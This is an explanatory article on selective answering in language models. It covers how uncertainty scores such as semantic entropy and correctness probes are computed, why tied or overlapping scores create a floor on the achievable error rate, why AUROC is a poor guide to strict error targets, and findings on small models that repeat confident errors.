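# Why uncertainty scores overlap for correct and incorrect answers, and when an abstention rule cannot reach a very low error rate

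## Answering only when an uncertainty score is low

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It nearly always answers when asked a question, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Selective answering, which most of the research literature calls selective prediction, filters these answers before they reach the reader. Software gives each answer a numerical uncertainty score, with a lower score meaning the answer is more likely to be correct. If the score is no higher than a chosen threshold, the reader gets the answer. Otherwise the system abstains, either returning nothing or handing the question to a person.

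The aim is a low error rate among the answers people see. This matters in fields such as medicine, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. The lowest achievable error rate depends heavily on how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How the scores are computed

The uncertainty score that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model already produces. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it writes gives the probability of the whole answer, and the negative logarithm of that product is the uncertainty score. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68 and the score is 0.38. Every further token multiplies the product by a number below one, so a long answer gets a high score simply because it is long.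 The usual correction is to divide the score by the number of tokens, which gives 0.13 here. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification. Another variant uses only the lowest token probability in the answer, which is 0.8 in this example.

Uncertainty is simpler to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the possible answers are few and their probabilities sum to one. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread. Its formula, −Σ p ln p, multiplies each option's probability by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and changes the sign. A model that puts 0.85 on option A and 0.05 on each of three others has an entropy of 0.59. Four equal options give the maximum, 1.39, and certainty in one option gives zero. In *Hierarchical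 Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use a simpler score, the negative natural logarithm of the chosen option's probability, which is 0.16 for option A.

When a question has no list of answer options, software can ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. An uncertainty score is then one minus the share of samples that match the answer the model would give. This works even when the model's owner doesn't reveal probabilities. It requires a rule for deciding when two answers match, which is harder to write for sentences than for numbers.

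One such rule uses semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced. It is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking the entropy over the groups. A second, smaller language model judges whether two answers imply each other in the context of the question, and they go in the same group if they do. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when these count as three answers and 0.33 when the two forms of "Paris" are merged. The lower figure better reflects the model's combined probability of 0.9 for Paris.

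When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues simply count samples. One of their examples is the question of what the cancer drug Sotorasib targets, to which a model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Suppose that out of ten samples seven say G12C, two say G12D and one names another protein. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

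−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Ten samples with ten different meanings would give an uncertainty score of 2.30, and ten samples that agree give zero, whether they agree on G12C or G12D.

The score can also be too high for a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which the model correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, and the grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the correct answer received a high uncertainty score. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a broader problem in *The Origins of Stochasticity*: some open-ended questions have many valid answers, so samples can vary widely even when all of them are correct.

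A correctness probe estimates uncertainty from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally while it processes the text. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier (a logistic regression) on the activations for many questions, each labelled by whether the model answered it correctly. For a new question, the probe outputs a probability that the answer is right, and one minus that probability is the uncertainty score. A probe needs labelled examples but no repeated sampling. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a similar probe did worse on questions that differed from its training data.

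### Ten answers in order of score

Suppose a model has answered ten questions and someone has checked the answers. The table lists the answers from the lowest uncertainty score to the highest. The last two columns show the results of setting the threshold at each row's score, so that the system gives that row's answer and all those above it in the table.

| Uncertainty score | Answer | Coverage | Accepted-answer error rate |
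|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | wrong | 10% | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 0.05 | right | 20% | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| 0.08 | right | 30% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| 0.11 | right | 40% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.19 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.24 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.37 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 0.52 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 0.70 | wrong | 90% | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| 0.91 | wrong | 100% | 4 of 10 (40%) |

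When the model answers every question, 40% of its answers are wrong. This is the base error rate, shown in the bottom row. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and the accepted-answer error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Papers call this second quantity selective risk or false discovery rate. With the threshold at 0.37, the system answers 70% of the questions and gets 14% of those wrong.

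Plotting the last column against coverage produces the risk–coverage curve. At full coverage, the curve always equals the base error rate. With a perfect ordering, all six correct answers would come first, and the curve would stay at zero up to 60% coverage. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.91 to 0.37 reduces the error rate considerably, but lowering it further increases the error rate because the answer with the lowest uncertainty score is wrong. Any threshold that accepts at least one answer accepts that one. One error in at most ten answers is an error rate of at least 10%, so a 5% target cannot be met on these ten questions.

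AUROC summarizes the ordering as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the lower score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a second score puts the same ten answers in the order right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong. It also orders 18 of the 24 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is the same, but its first three answers contain no error. AUROC averages over the whole range of scores, while a strict error target depends on the answers with the lowest scores. Phillips and colleagues therefore argue that a good AUROC is weak evidence that a system can meet such a target.

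Actual scores fall short of perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.69 for both entropy without the grouping step and their probe. The gaps are smaller in other comparisons. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested how well different scores predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can solve a maths problem at least once in five attempts. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the lowest token probability reached 0.76, agreement among five samples 0.78 and semantic entropy 0.75. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods. Two that measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another performed best overall, though the results varied with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. No score is sure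 to be the best for a new model and a new set of questions.

### From the reject option to a promised error rate

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, asked how machines that read printed characters, some worn or smudged, could make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the general rule and the relation between the error and rejection rates. In its usual form, the rule assigns a penalty to rejecting an input. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. By 1992 the trade-off had become a practical measure of performance. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed it for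 handwritten digits with data from more than 25 organisations.

Machine-learning researchers have since developed many variations on this reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for rejecting an input. It may be of a kind the model handles badly, for example because it is ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. They also warn that when a system bases its rejections on the model's confidence, the quality of those rejections depends largely on the quality of the confidence measure.

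Chow's formulation has two practical drawbacks. It assumes that the true probabilities are known, and it requires a penalty for abstaining, which is often hard to set (for example, when a self-driving car hands control back to the driver). A later formulation drops the penalty and maximizes coverage while keeping the error rate on accepted answers within a target. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which answers the questions with the lowest chance of error and rejects the rest. A score therefore only has to rank questions correctly by their chance of error. The target applies to the average over accepted answers, so a system with a 5% target may accept a question with an 8% chance of error if easier questions keep the average within 5%.

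In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the field, defined coverage and risk, and studied which combinations of the two are achievable. They also gave an early example of the difficulty with strict error targets by showing that a learner that must guarantee zero errors sometimes has to reject every input, even when a perfect classifier exists.

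In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave a method for applying this idea to neural networks. Given a trained network and any score that ranks its outputs, the method uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the error rate under a target with high probability. Their network for sorting small photographs into ten classes was right 93.5% of the time. With a 1% error target, it answered for 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

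Work on language models uses much the same method. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a calibration set, which is a set of labelled questions kept separate from the test questions. The user picks a target risk α, say 5%, and a failure probability δ, say 10%. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate, a cautious estimate that allows for chance in a finite sample. The calibrated abstention rule uses the highest threshold whose bound is no greater than α. The failure probability δ accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set. If many people each drew their own set and ran the procedure, at most about one in ten would get a threshold whose true error rate exceeds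 5%.

If no threshold passes, the procedure reports that the risk level is unattainable. The guarantee still holds, because a system that answers nothing makes no errors. This result can occur either because no threshold has a true error rate below 5%, or because one does but the calibration set is too small to certify it.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the calibration questions and future questions are as alike as if they had been shuffled together and split at random into two sets. Salem and colleagues found that when the mix of question groups changed after calibration, a standard procedure of this type exceeded its allowed error rate in up to 47% of trials.

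### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on this subject use "calibrated" to describe both scores and thresholds. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of answers with a stated 80% chance of being right are right. A threshold is calibrated if someone has chosen it on labelled data to meet an error target.

A score can have either property without the other. Squaring every score in the table of ten answers destroys any match with real probabilities but keeps the order, so a threshold of 0.37 squared accepts the same seven answers as before. Giving all ten answers a 40% chance of being wrong matches the base error rate exactly, so the score is perfectly calibrated in the first sense. But it is useless for abstention, because every threshold accepts either all ten answers or none. Phillips and colleagues therefore check the thresholds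 directly. They set target error rates between 5% and 30%, choose a threshold for each, and average the gap between the target and the error rate on test questions.

In Chow's setting, the system compares the threshold with the true chance of error on each input. If every accepted input has less than a 5% chance of error, the expected error rate across them is also below 5%, and a stricter threshold can never raise it. The scores available for language models don't guarantee this. Dong and Shinnou note that these scores may track correctness on average without cleanly separating right answers from wrong ones, and some wrong answers get scores as low as any. Lowering the threshold then rejects right answers along with wrong ones, and the error rate can level off or even rise, so there may be no threshold that meets the target.

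## A worked example with 1,000 questions and a five percent target

Whether any threshold meets a target error rate depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the uncertainty score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A single inequality connects these two factors in terms of true error rates, the rates over every question the system might face. Certifying a target from a finite calibration set is harder than meeting it in terms of true rates.

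### The condition for meeting a target

Let π be the base error rate, and suppose a threshold accepts a share c of the model's right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. The accepted right answers make up (1 − π)c of all questions and the accepted wrong answers make up πw, so the accepted-answer error rate is

πw / (πw + (1 − π)c).

Rearranging shows that this is no greater than the target α exactly when

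c / w ≥ π(1 − α) / ((1 − π)α).

The left side, the acceptance ratio, equals 1 when the system answers everything and stays near 1 at every threshold if the score is no better than chance. The right side, the required ratio, depends only on the base error rate and the target. For a 5% target, it is 19 times the model's odds of being wrong, π/(1 − π). The target is attainable if the acceptance ratio reaches the required ratio at one or more thresholds.

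Dong and Shinnou measured base error rates on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The open model Vicuna-7B got 41.0% of them wrong and Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% wrong. To reach a 5% error rate, a threshold for Vicuna-7B must accept right answers at 13.2 times the rate of wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the required ratio is 3.8. The table also covers two other targets and a model with a 30% base error rate.

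| Base error rate | Required ratio, 10% target | Required ratio, 5% target | Required ratio, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 8.1 | 42.4 |
| 41% | 6.3 | 13.2 | 68.8 |

Moving from a 5% target to a 1% target multiplies the required ratio by about five, whatever the model.

### The 1,000 questions

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, so its base error rate is 30%. The uncertainty score has three levels. The lowest level contains 400 right answers and 40 wrong ones.

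| Highest level accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Acceptance ratio | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 40 | 44% | 4.3 | 9.1% |
| Medium | 600 | 100 | 70% | 2.6 | 14.3% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 100% | 1.0 | 30.0% |

The strictest threshold accepts 57.1% of the right answers and 13.3% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 4.3. The ratio must be at least 3.9 for a 10% target and 8.1 for a 5% target, so the rule can meet the 10% target, at 44% coverage, but not the 5% target.

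Checking only the strictest threshold works here because the error rate rises at each looser one. It doesn't always rise this way, as the earlier list of ten answers showed. Dong and Shinnou call the error rate "near-monotonic", which allows for exceptions, and calibration methods that assume a steady rise can miss their target slightly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) includes an image classification test with a required accuracy of 90%, in which the uncorrected method ended just below 90% and a corrected version just above it.

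In the 1,000-question example, the 5% target is out of reach even without the assumption of a steady rise. Every threshold that accepts anything accepts the 40 wrong answers at the lowest level. The best conceivable outcome is to accept all 700 right answers along with those 40, and 40 out of 740 is still 5.4%. With 700 right answers in total, 37 wrong ones at the lowest level are enough to rule out a 5% error rate, however well the score orders the rest. (Even a perfect score would have to leave 264 of the questions unanswered.)

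The assumption matters if the target is 6%. The strictest threshold has an error rate of 9.1%, which is too high. But if the medium level held 227 right answers and no wrong ones, the next threshold would accept 627 right answers and 40 wrong ones, for an error rate just under 6%.

### Tied scores

A threshold accepts either all the answers that share a score or none of them. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers therefore accepts all 440 with the lowest score, and 9.1% of those are wrong. Phillips and colleagues call this kind of minimum a "risk floor".

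Scores based on repeated sampling produce many such ties. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten samples agree. If the software counts samples, the next possible value is 0.33, which occurs when one sample differs. Ten samples can produce at most 42 different values, so thousands of questions must share them. In Phillips and colleagues' tests, which used ten samples per question, many of Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions had a semantic entropy of zero or close to it, and some of those answers were wrong. Drawing more samples would separate some of these answers, but not those that the model repeats every time.

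In the extreme case, every answer has the same score. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes an imaginary stock-market model that is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The user always accepts every prediction, so the error rate stays at 5% and no lower target can be reached. A second imaginary model is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. A user who ignores the predictions at 0.4 keeps the other 40%, which are all correct.

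When answers are tied, a system can accept some of them at random instead of accepting all or none. The optimal strategy that Franc and colleagues derived does this for inputs exactly at the threshold. In the 1,000-question example with a 10% target, the system could accept all 440 answers at the lowest uncertainty level and a random 12% of the 260 at the medium level. The expected error rate would rise from 9.1% to 10%, and coverage would grow from 44% to 47%. Random selection can't lower the minimum error rate, though, because a random half of the 440 answers would still have a 9.1% error rate on average.

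### Continuous scores

Scores computed from token probabilities rarely tie, so a threshold can be strict enough to accept a single answer, but there can still be a minimum error rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 255 of the 300 wrong answers have higher uncertainty scores than any right answer, and the scores of the other 45 follow the same distribution as those of the right answers. A threshold that accepts all 700 right answers and those 45 wrong ones has an error rate of 45 out of 745, or 6.0%, at 74.5% coverage. A stricter threshold that accepts half of the right answers also accepts about half of the 45, so the error rate is still about 6.0% at 37% coverage. The same is true at 7% coverage. The acceptance ratio never rises above 6.7 except by chance, and meeting a 5% target requires a ratio of 8.1.

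The general rule uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a given score is among right answers than among wrong ones. If this ratio is highest at the strictest end of the scale, where its value approaches L, the lowest possible error rate is

π / (π + (1 − π)L).

Requiring this to be at most α gives the same inequality as before, with L in place of c/w. If the base error rate is 30% and L = 5, the smallest α that satisfies it is 7.9%.

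The formula comes from the statistics of multiple testing, in which researchers run thousands of tests at once, for example one per gene, and want few false discoveries. A real effect corresponds to a right answer, and the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) corresponds to the uncertainty score. *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures* (Neuvial, 2010) gives the minimum in this form, building on a result from *On the performance of FDR control* (Chi, 2007). Chi showed that when the likelihood ratio has an upper limit, as it does for the common t-test, the false discovery rate among actual discoveries can't go below a fixed positive value. This minimum applies to every procedure that uses the same test statistics, so a better way of choosing the threshold doesn't remove it. Removing it would require different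 statistics or a different mix of real and absent effects.

Chi also found that a standard procedure can appear to meet a target below the minimum. Under the usual definition, a run with no discoveries has a false discovery rate of zero. When the target is too strict, the procedure often discovers nothing, and these zeros lower the average. In runs with discoveries, the rate is at the minimum, and the number of discoveries stays small however many tests there are. The same applies to a system that meets its error target mainly by answering nothing.

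With some continuous scores, a strict enough threshold can meet any error target above zero. This is true if the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with the right answers centred lower, because the likelihood ratio of right to wrong answers then grows without limit as the score falls. However, the system may have to abstain on most questions. With a base error rate of 30% and an AUROC of 0.75, it can reach a 5% error rate only by answering about 7% of questions. If the right answers' scores are bunched more tightly than the wrong answers' scores, the ratio instead rises to a peak and then falls towards zero as the score decreases. The lowest scores then belong mostly to wrong answers, so the strictest threshold no longer gives the lowest error rate.

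Real classifiers with continuous scores can also have a minimum error rate. Galil and colleagues tested 523 image classifiers on ImageNet, where each photograph must be assigned to one of 1,000 categories. They used the probability the classifier gave its chosen category as the score. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not guarantee an accuracy above 95% at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM was less accurate over the whole test but exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

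### Changing the score or the model

A developer who needs a 5% error rate in the 1,000-question example can look for a better uncertainty score or a better model. Either can work, and each changes a different side of the inequality. The numbers here are also invented.

Suppose a second score for the same 1,000 answers, perhaps from a correctness probe, puts 300 right answers and 10 wrong ones at its lowest level. The error rate there is 10 out of 310, or 3.2%. The required ratio is still 8.1, because the model hasn't changed, but the acceptance ratio rises from 4.3 to 12.9. Coverage falls from 44% to 31%, because the lowest level now has 100 fewer right answers as well as 30 fewer wrong ones.

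Now suppose a stronger model, used with the original kind of score, gets 850 questions right and 150 wrong, and the score's lowest level contains 600 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Accepting only those answers gives an error rate of 4.0% at 62.5% coverage. The acceptance ratio is 4.2, slightly lower than the first model's 4.3, so the score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The target is attainable because the lower base error rate cuts the required ratio from 8.1 to 3.4.

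| System | Lowest level (right / wrong) | Coverage | Acceptance ratio | Required ratio, 5% target | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and score | 400 / 40 | 44% | 4.3 | 8.1 | 9.1% |
| Same model, second score | 300 / 10 | 31% | 12.9 | 8.1 | 3.2% |
| Stronger model, original kind of score | 600 / 25 | 62.5% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.0% |

A more accurate model can also fail to meet the target. Suppose it made 150 errors, and 50 of them were at the lowest uncertainty level with 600 right answers. The error rate at that level would be 7.7%. Even if a threshold accepted all 850 right answers and no other errors, the rate would be 5.6%, so no threshold could meet the target. This model would make half as many errors as the original, but more of them at the lowest level. EfficientNet-V2-XL is a real model that could not meet a strict target despite its higher overall accuracy. Across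 all 523 classifiers, Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between accuracy and AUROC, so more accurate classifiers were not, in general, better at ranking their own answers.

### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

In the 1,000-question example, the second score makes a 5% target attainable, but it need not have a higher AUROC than the first. The next table repeats the levels of the first score and fills in the other levels of the second with invented numbers.

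| Level | First score (right / wrong) | Error rate up to this level | Second score (right / wrong) | Error rate up to this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 / 40 | 9.1% | 300 / 10 | 3.2% |
| Medium | 200 / 60 | 14.3% | 300 / 110 | 16.7% |
| High | 100 / 200 | 30.0% | 100 / 180 | 30.0% |

Pairing each of the 700 right answers with each of the 300 wrong ones gives 210,000 pairs. A pair counts as one if the right answer has the lower uncertainty score and as one half if the two are tied. Under the first score, each right answer at the low level scores lower than 260 wrong answers and ties with 40, which counts as 280. The 400 right answers at that level contribute 112,000. The medium level adds 46,000 and the high level 10,000, for a total of 168,000. The second score's three levels contribute 88,500, 70,500 and 9,000, which is also 168,000. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 168,000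 / 210,000 = 0.80.

The second score has a lower error rate at the low level but many more wrong answers at the medium level, and these two differences cancel in the AUROC. Only the second score can meet a 5% target. For a 15% target, the first is better because it allows 70% coverage, while the second allows only 31%.

AUROC can be an even poorer guide to whether the target is attainable. Suppose all 700 right answers and 37 wrong ones share the lowest uncertainty score, and the other 263 wrong answers have higher scores. The AUROC is 0.94, but the lowest achievable error rate is 5.02%, so the 5% target is unattainable. Now suppose 20 right answers share the lowest score and the other 980 answers are tied at a higher one. The AUROC is 0.51, barely better than chance, but the system can answer 2% of the questions with no errors.

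AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, with one point for each threshold. The acceptance ratio at a threshold is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. To meet the 5% target in this example, the curve must have a point on or above a line of slope 8.1. That line reaches the top of the graph where the system accepts only 12% of the wrong answers. The shape of the curve to the right of that doesn't affect whether the system can meet the target, though it accounts for most of the area.

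Drug researchers have met the same problem. They use software to rank many compounds, then test only those near the top in the laboratory. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009) point out in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* that AUROC amounts to an average of the active compounds' ranks, so low-ranked active compounds quickly offset high-ranked ones. In one of their examples, a method placed six of ten active compounds among the first 16 of 749, and one at position 744. That one compound lowers the AUROC by about 0.10 but doesn't affect the top of the list.

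*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, from the same field, defends AUROC as a reliable guide to early performance because it uses all the data and so has less statistical noise than measures based on a few top-ranked items. It accepts that a single AUROC may mislead, and says that AUROC and early performance agree closely in averages over many cases. Those averages help when choosing a method for general use, but a developer who needs a 5% error rate from one model on one kind of question has a single case, where Zhao and colleagues' objection carries more weight. A very low AUROC can still be a useful warning. EfficientNet-V2-XL, which could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, had the lowest AUROC of the classifiers Galil and colleagues tested.

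Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy and a correctness probe on trivia questions answered by the small open model Gemma 3 4B. Both had an AUROC of 0.752, but the error rate on test questions differed from the target by an average of 21.5 percentage points with semantic entropy and 7.4 points with the probe. The test set had only about 150 questions, and the 21.5-point figure varied widely when the researchers resampled the data, so the true difference between the two methods could be much smaller.

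Other summary measures, such as the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, don't solve the problem. This area averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), it favours models that are already accurate when they answer everything, and a score with a higher AUROC doesn't necessarily have a larger area.

A more direct measure is the highest coverage at which the error rate stays within the target. Galil and colleagues recommend it when an application requires a specific error rate, and *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports it alongside AUROC. In the 1,000-question example with a 5% target, this coverage is zero for the first score and 31% for the second. On a real test set, a coverage slightly above zero is weak evidence that the target is attainable,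 because a threshold that accepts only the answer with the lowest score has an error rate of zero if that answer happens to be right.

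## Wrong answers the model repeats every time

In the 1,000-question example, 40 wrong answers share the lowest uncertainty score. When the score is semantic entropy, a wrong answer scores this low because the model repeats it in every sample. Semantic entropy is computed without checking whether the answers are correct, so it is zero even when all the samples contain the same mistake.

If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p on each independent draw, all k samples give that answer with probability pᵏ.

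| Probability of the wrong answer on each draw | All 5 samples agree on it | All 10 agree | All 100 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 37% |

Extra samples soon reveal disagreement about an answer with p = 0.8, but they help far less at p = 0.99 and not at all at p = 1. The formula applies equally to right answers, so extra samples also reveal disagreement about those. With 100 samples, a right answer with p = 0.95 almost never gets full agreement, so the threshold has to allow some disagreement or the system will reject nearly everything.

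The sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, also affects how often the model repeats an answer. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and lower values shift them towards the most likely option. If two possible one-token answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. The chance that ten samples all give the first answer then rises from 11% to 55%.

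Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. These consistent errors still count against an error target.

### Four small models on trivia and medicine

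Phillips and colleagues measured the effect on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, BioASQ covers biomedical research, and MedicalQA consists of medical multiple-choice questions rewritten without the options. For each question, the model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and another language model marked it right or wrong. The researchers calculated entropy from ten more answers, generated at a temperature of 1. For each model and question set, they used 700 questions for training, 150 for choosing the threshold and 150 for testing.

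The researchers compared three entropy-based scores. The first two were the average negative log probability per token and semantic entropy. The third came from a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether semantic entropy will be high, which avoids repeated sampling. Their correctness probe uses the activations at the end of the question, so a system could abstain before generating an answer. A logistic regression then combined the probe's output with one entropy-based score at a time.

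Many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, have a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold on that score can separate them. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. The table shows how well each score ranked the TriviaQA answers for all four models. The correlation compares the rankings from semantic entropy and the probe, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

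| Model | Base error rate | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, combined | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.8% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.7% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 28.5% | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

The probe ranked Qwen's answers better than semantic entropy did, but semantic entropy did better for Llama and Ministral. The moderate correlations between the two scores suggest that they carry partly different information, which is a reason to combine them. But the combination beat both scores only for Qwen and Gemma. On BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the average AUROC across the four models from 0.76 to 0.74. Phillips and colleagues describe the AUROC gains from combining as consistent, which is truer of the two less compute-intensive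 entropy-based scores than of semantic entropy.

One possible reason is that the regression merging the scores was trained on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the regression may give the probe too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a mild bias of this sort.

The benefit of adding the probe is clearer at strict targets. Ministral 8B got about half of the BioASQ questions wrong. With any of the three entropy-based scores alone, the error rate among accepted answers did not fall below 15% at any useful coverage. When a threshold was calibrated to a stricter target, the test error rate was far above that target. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate and brought test error rates closer to the targets. The next table gives the average gap between target and test error rate for targets from 5%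 to 30%.

| Entropy-based score (Ministral 8B, BioASQ) | Gap without the probe | Gap with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log probability | 18.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Semantic entropy | 7.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Classifier that predicts semantic entropy | 10.0 points | 6.9 points |

For semantic entropy, the one-point change is smaller than the variation across resamples of the test data. A threshold that accepts a fifth of the test questions passes only 30 answers, so going from four errors to five raises the error rate from 13% to 17%. Still, the result illustrates why AUROC can mislead. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered Ministral's AUROC on BioASQ from 0.81 to 0.79 but improved performance at strict targets.

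MedicalQA was the exception. Ministral got 77% of those questions wrong, and the probe's AUROC was 0.57, not much better than chance. Semantic entropy alone missed its targets by an average of 19.6 points, and the combination missed by 53.2. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right. At this accuracy, the 700 training questions include only about 160 right answers. The targets were also very demanding. A 5% error rate would require accepting right answers at 63 times the rate of wrong ones, and even a 30% error rate would require a ratio of 7.7.

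Gemma 3 4B did worse still on MedicalQA, with 83% of its answers wrong. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79, but the average gap grew from 51.9 points to 65.7. When a rule answers nothing, the researchers use the base error rate as its error rate. Under that convention, a rule that abstained at every target would have a gap of about 65.7 points, so the better ranking apparently did not help at these error rates.

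These results all come from small models and from answers short enough to compare with a reference answer. Phillips and colleagues say the pattern may differ in larger models, and they did not test long texts or multi-step reasoning.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, found that a model that repeats a wrong answer has often learned the right one. They asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times and kept the questions that the model answered correctly every time. These made up about 66% of the questions from TriviaQA and 32% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They then asked the same questions under different but harmless prompts. Some were simple requests for accuracy, and others imitated an ordinary user asking for help.

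The models now got 4% to 6% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the others. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses, it named the Arctic fox.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers in a set with equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of these errors fell on the certain side, depending on the model, the question set and the measure. For the base version of Mistral 7B, 11% of the TriviaQA errors and 20% of the Natural Questions errors counted as certain by semantic entropy. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported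 in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range of 10% to 40%. Its prompts were written in the voice of a child or described two students taking a test.

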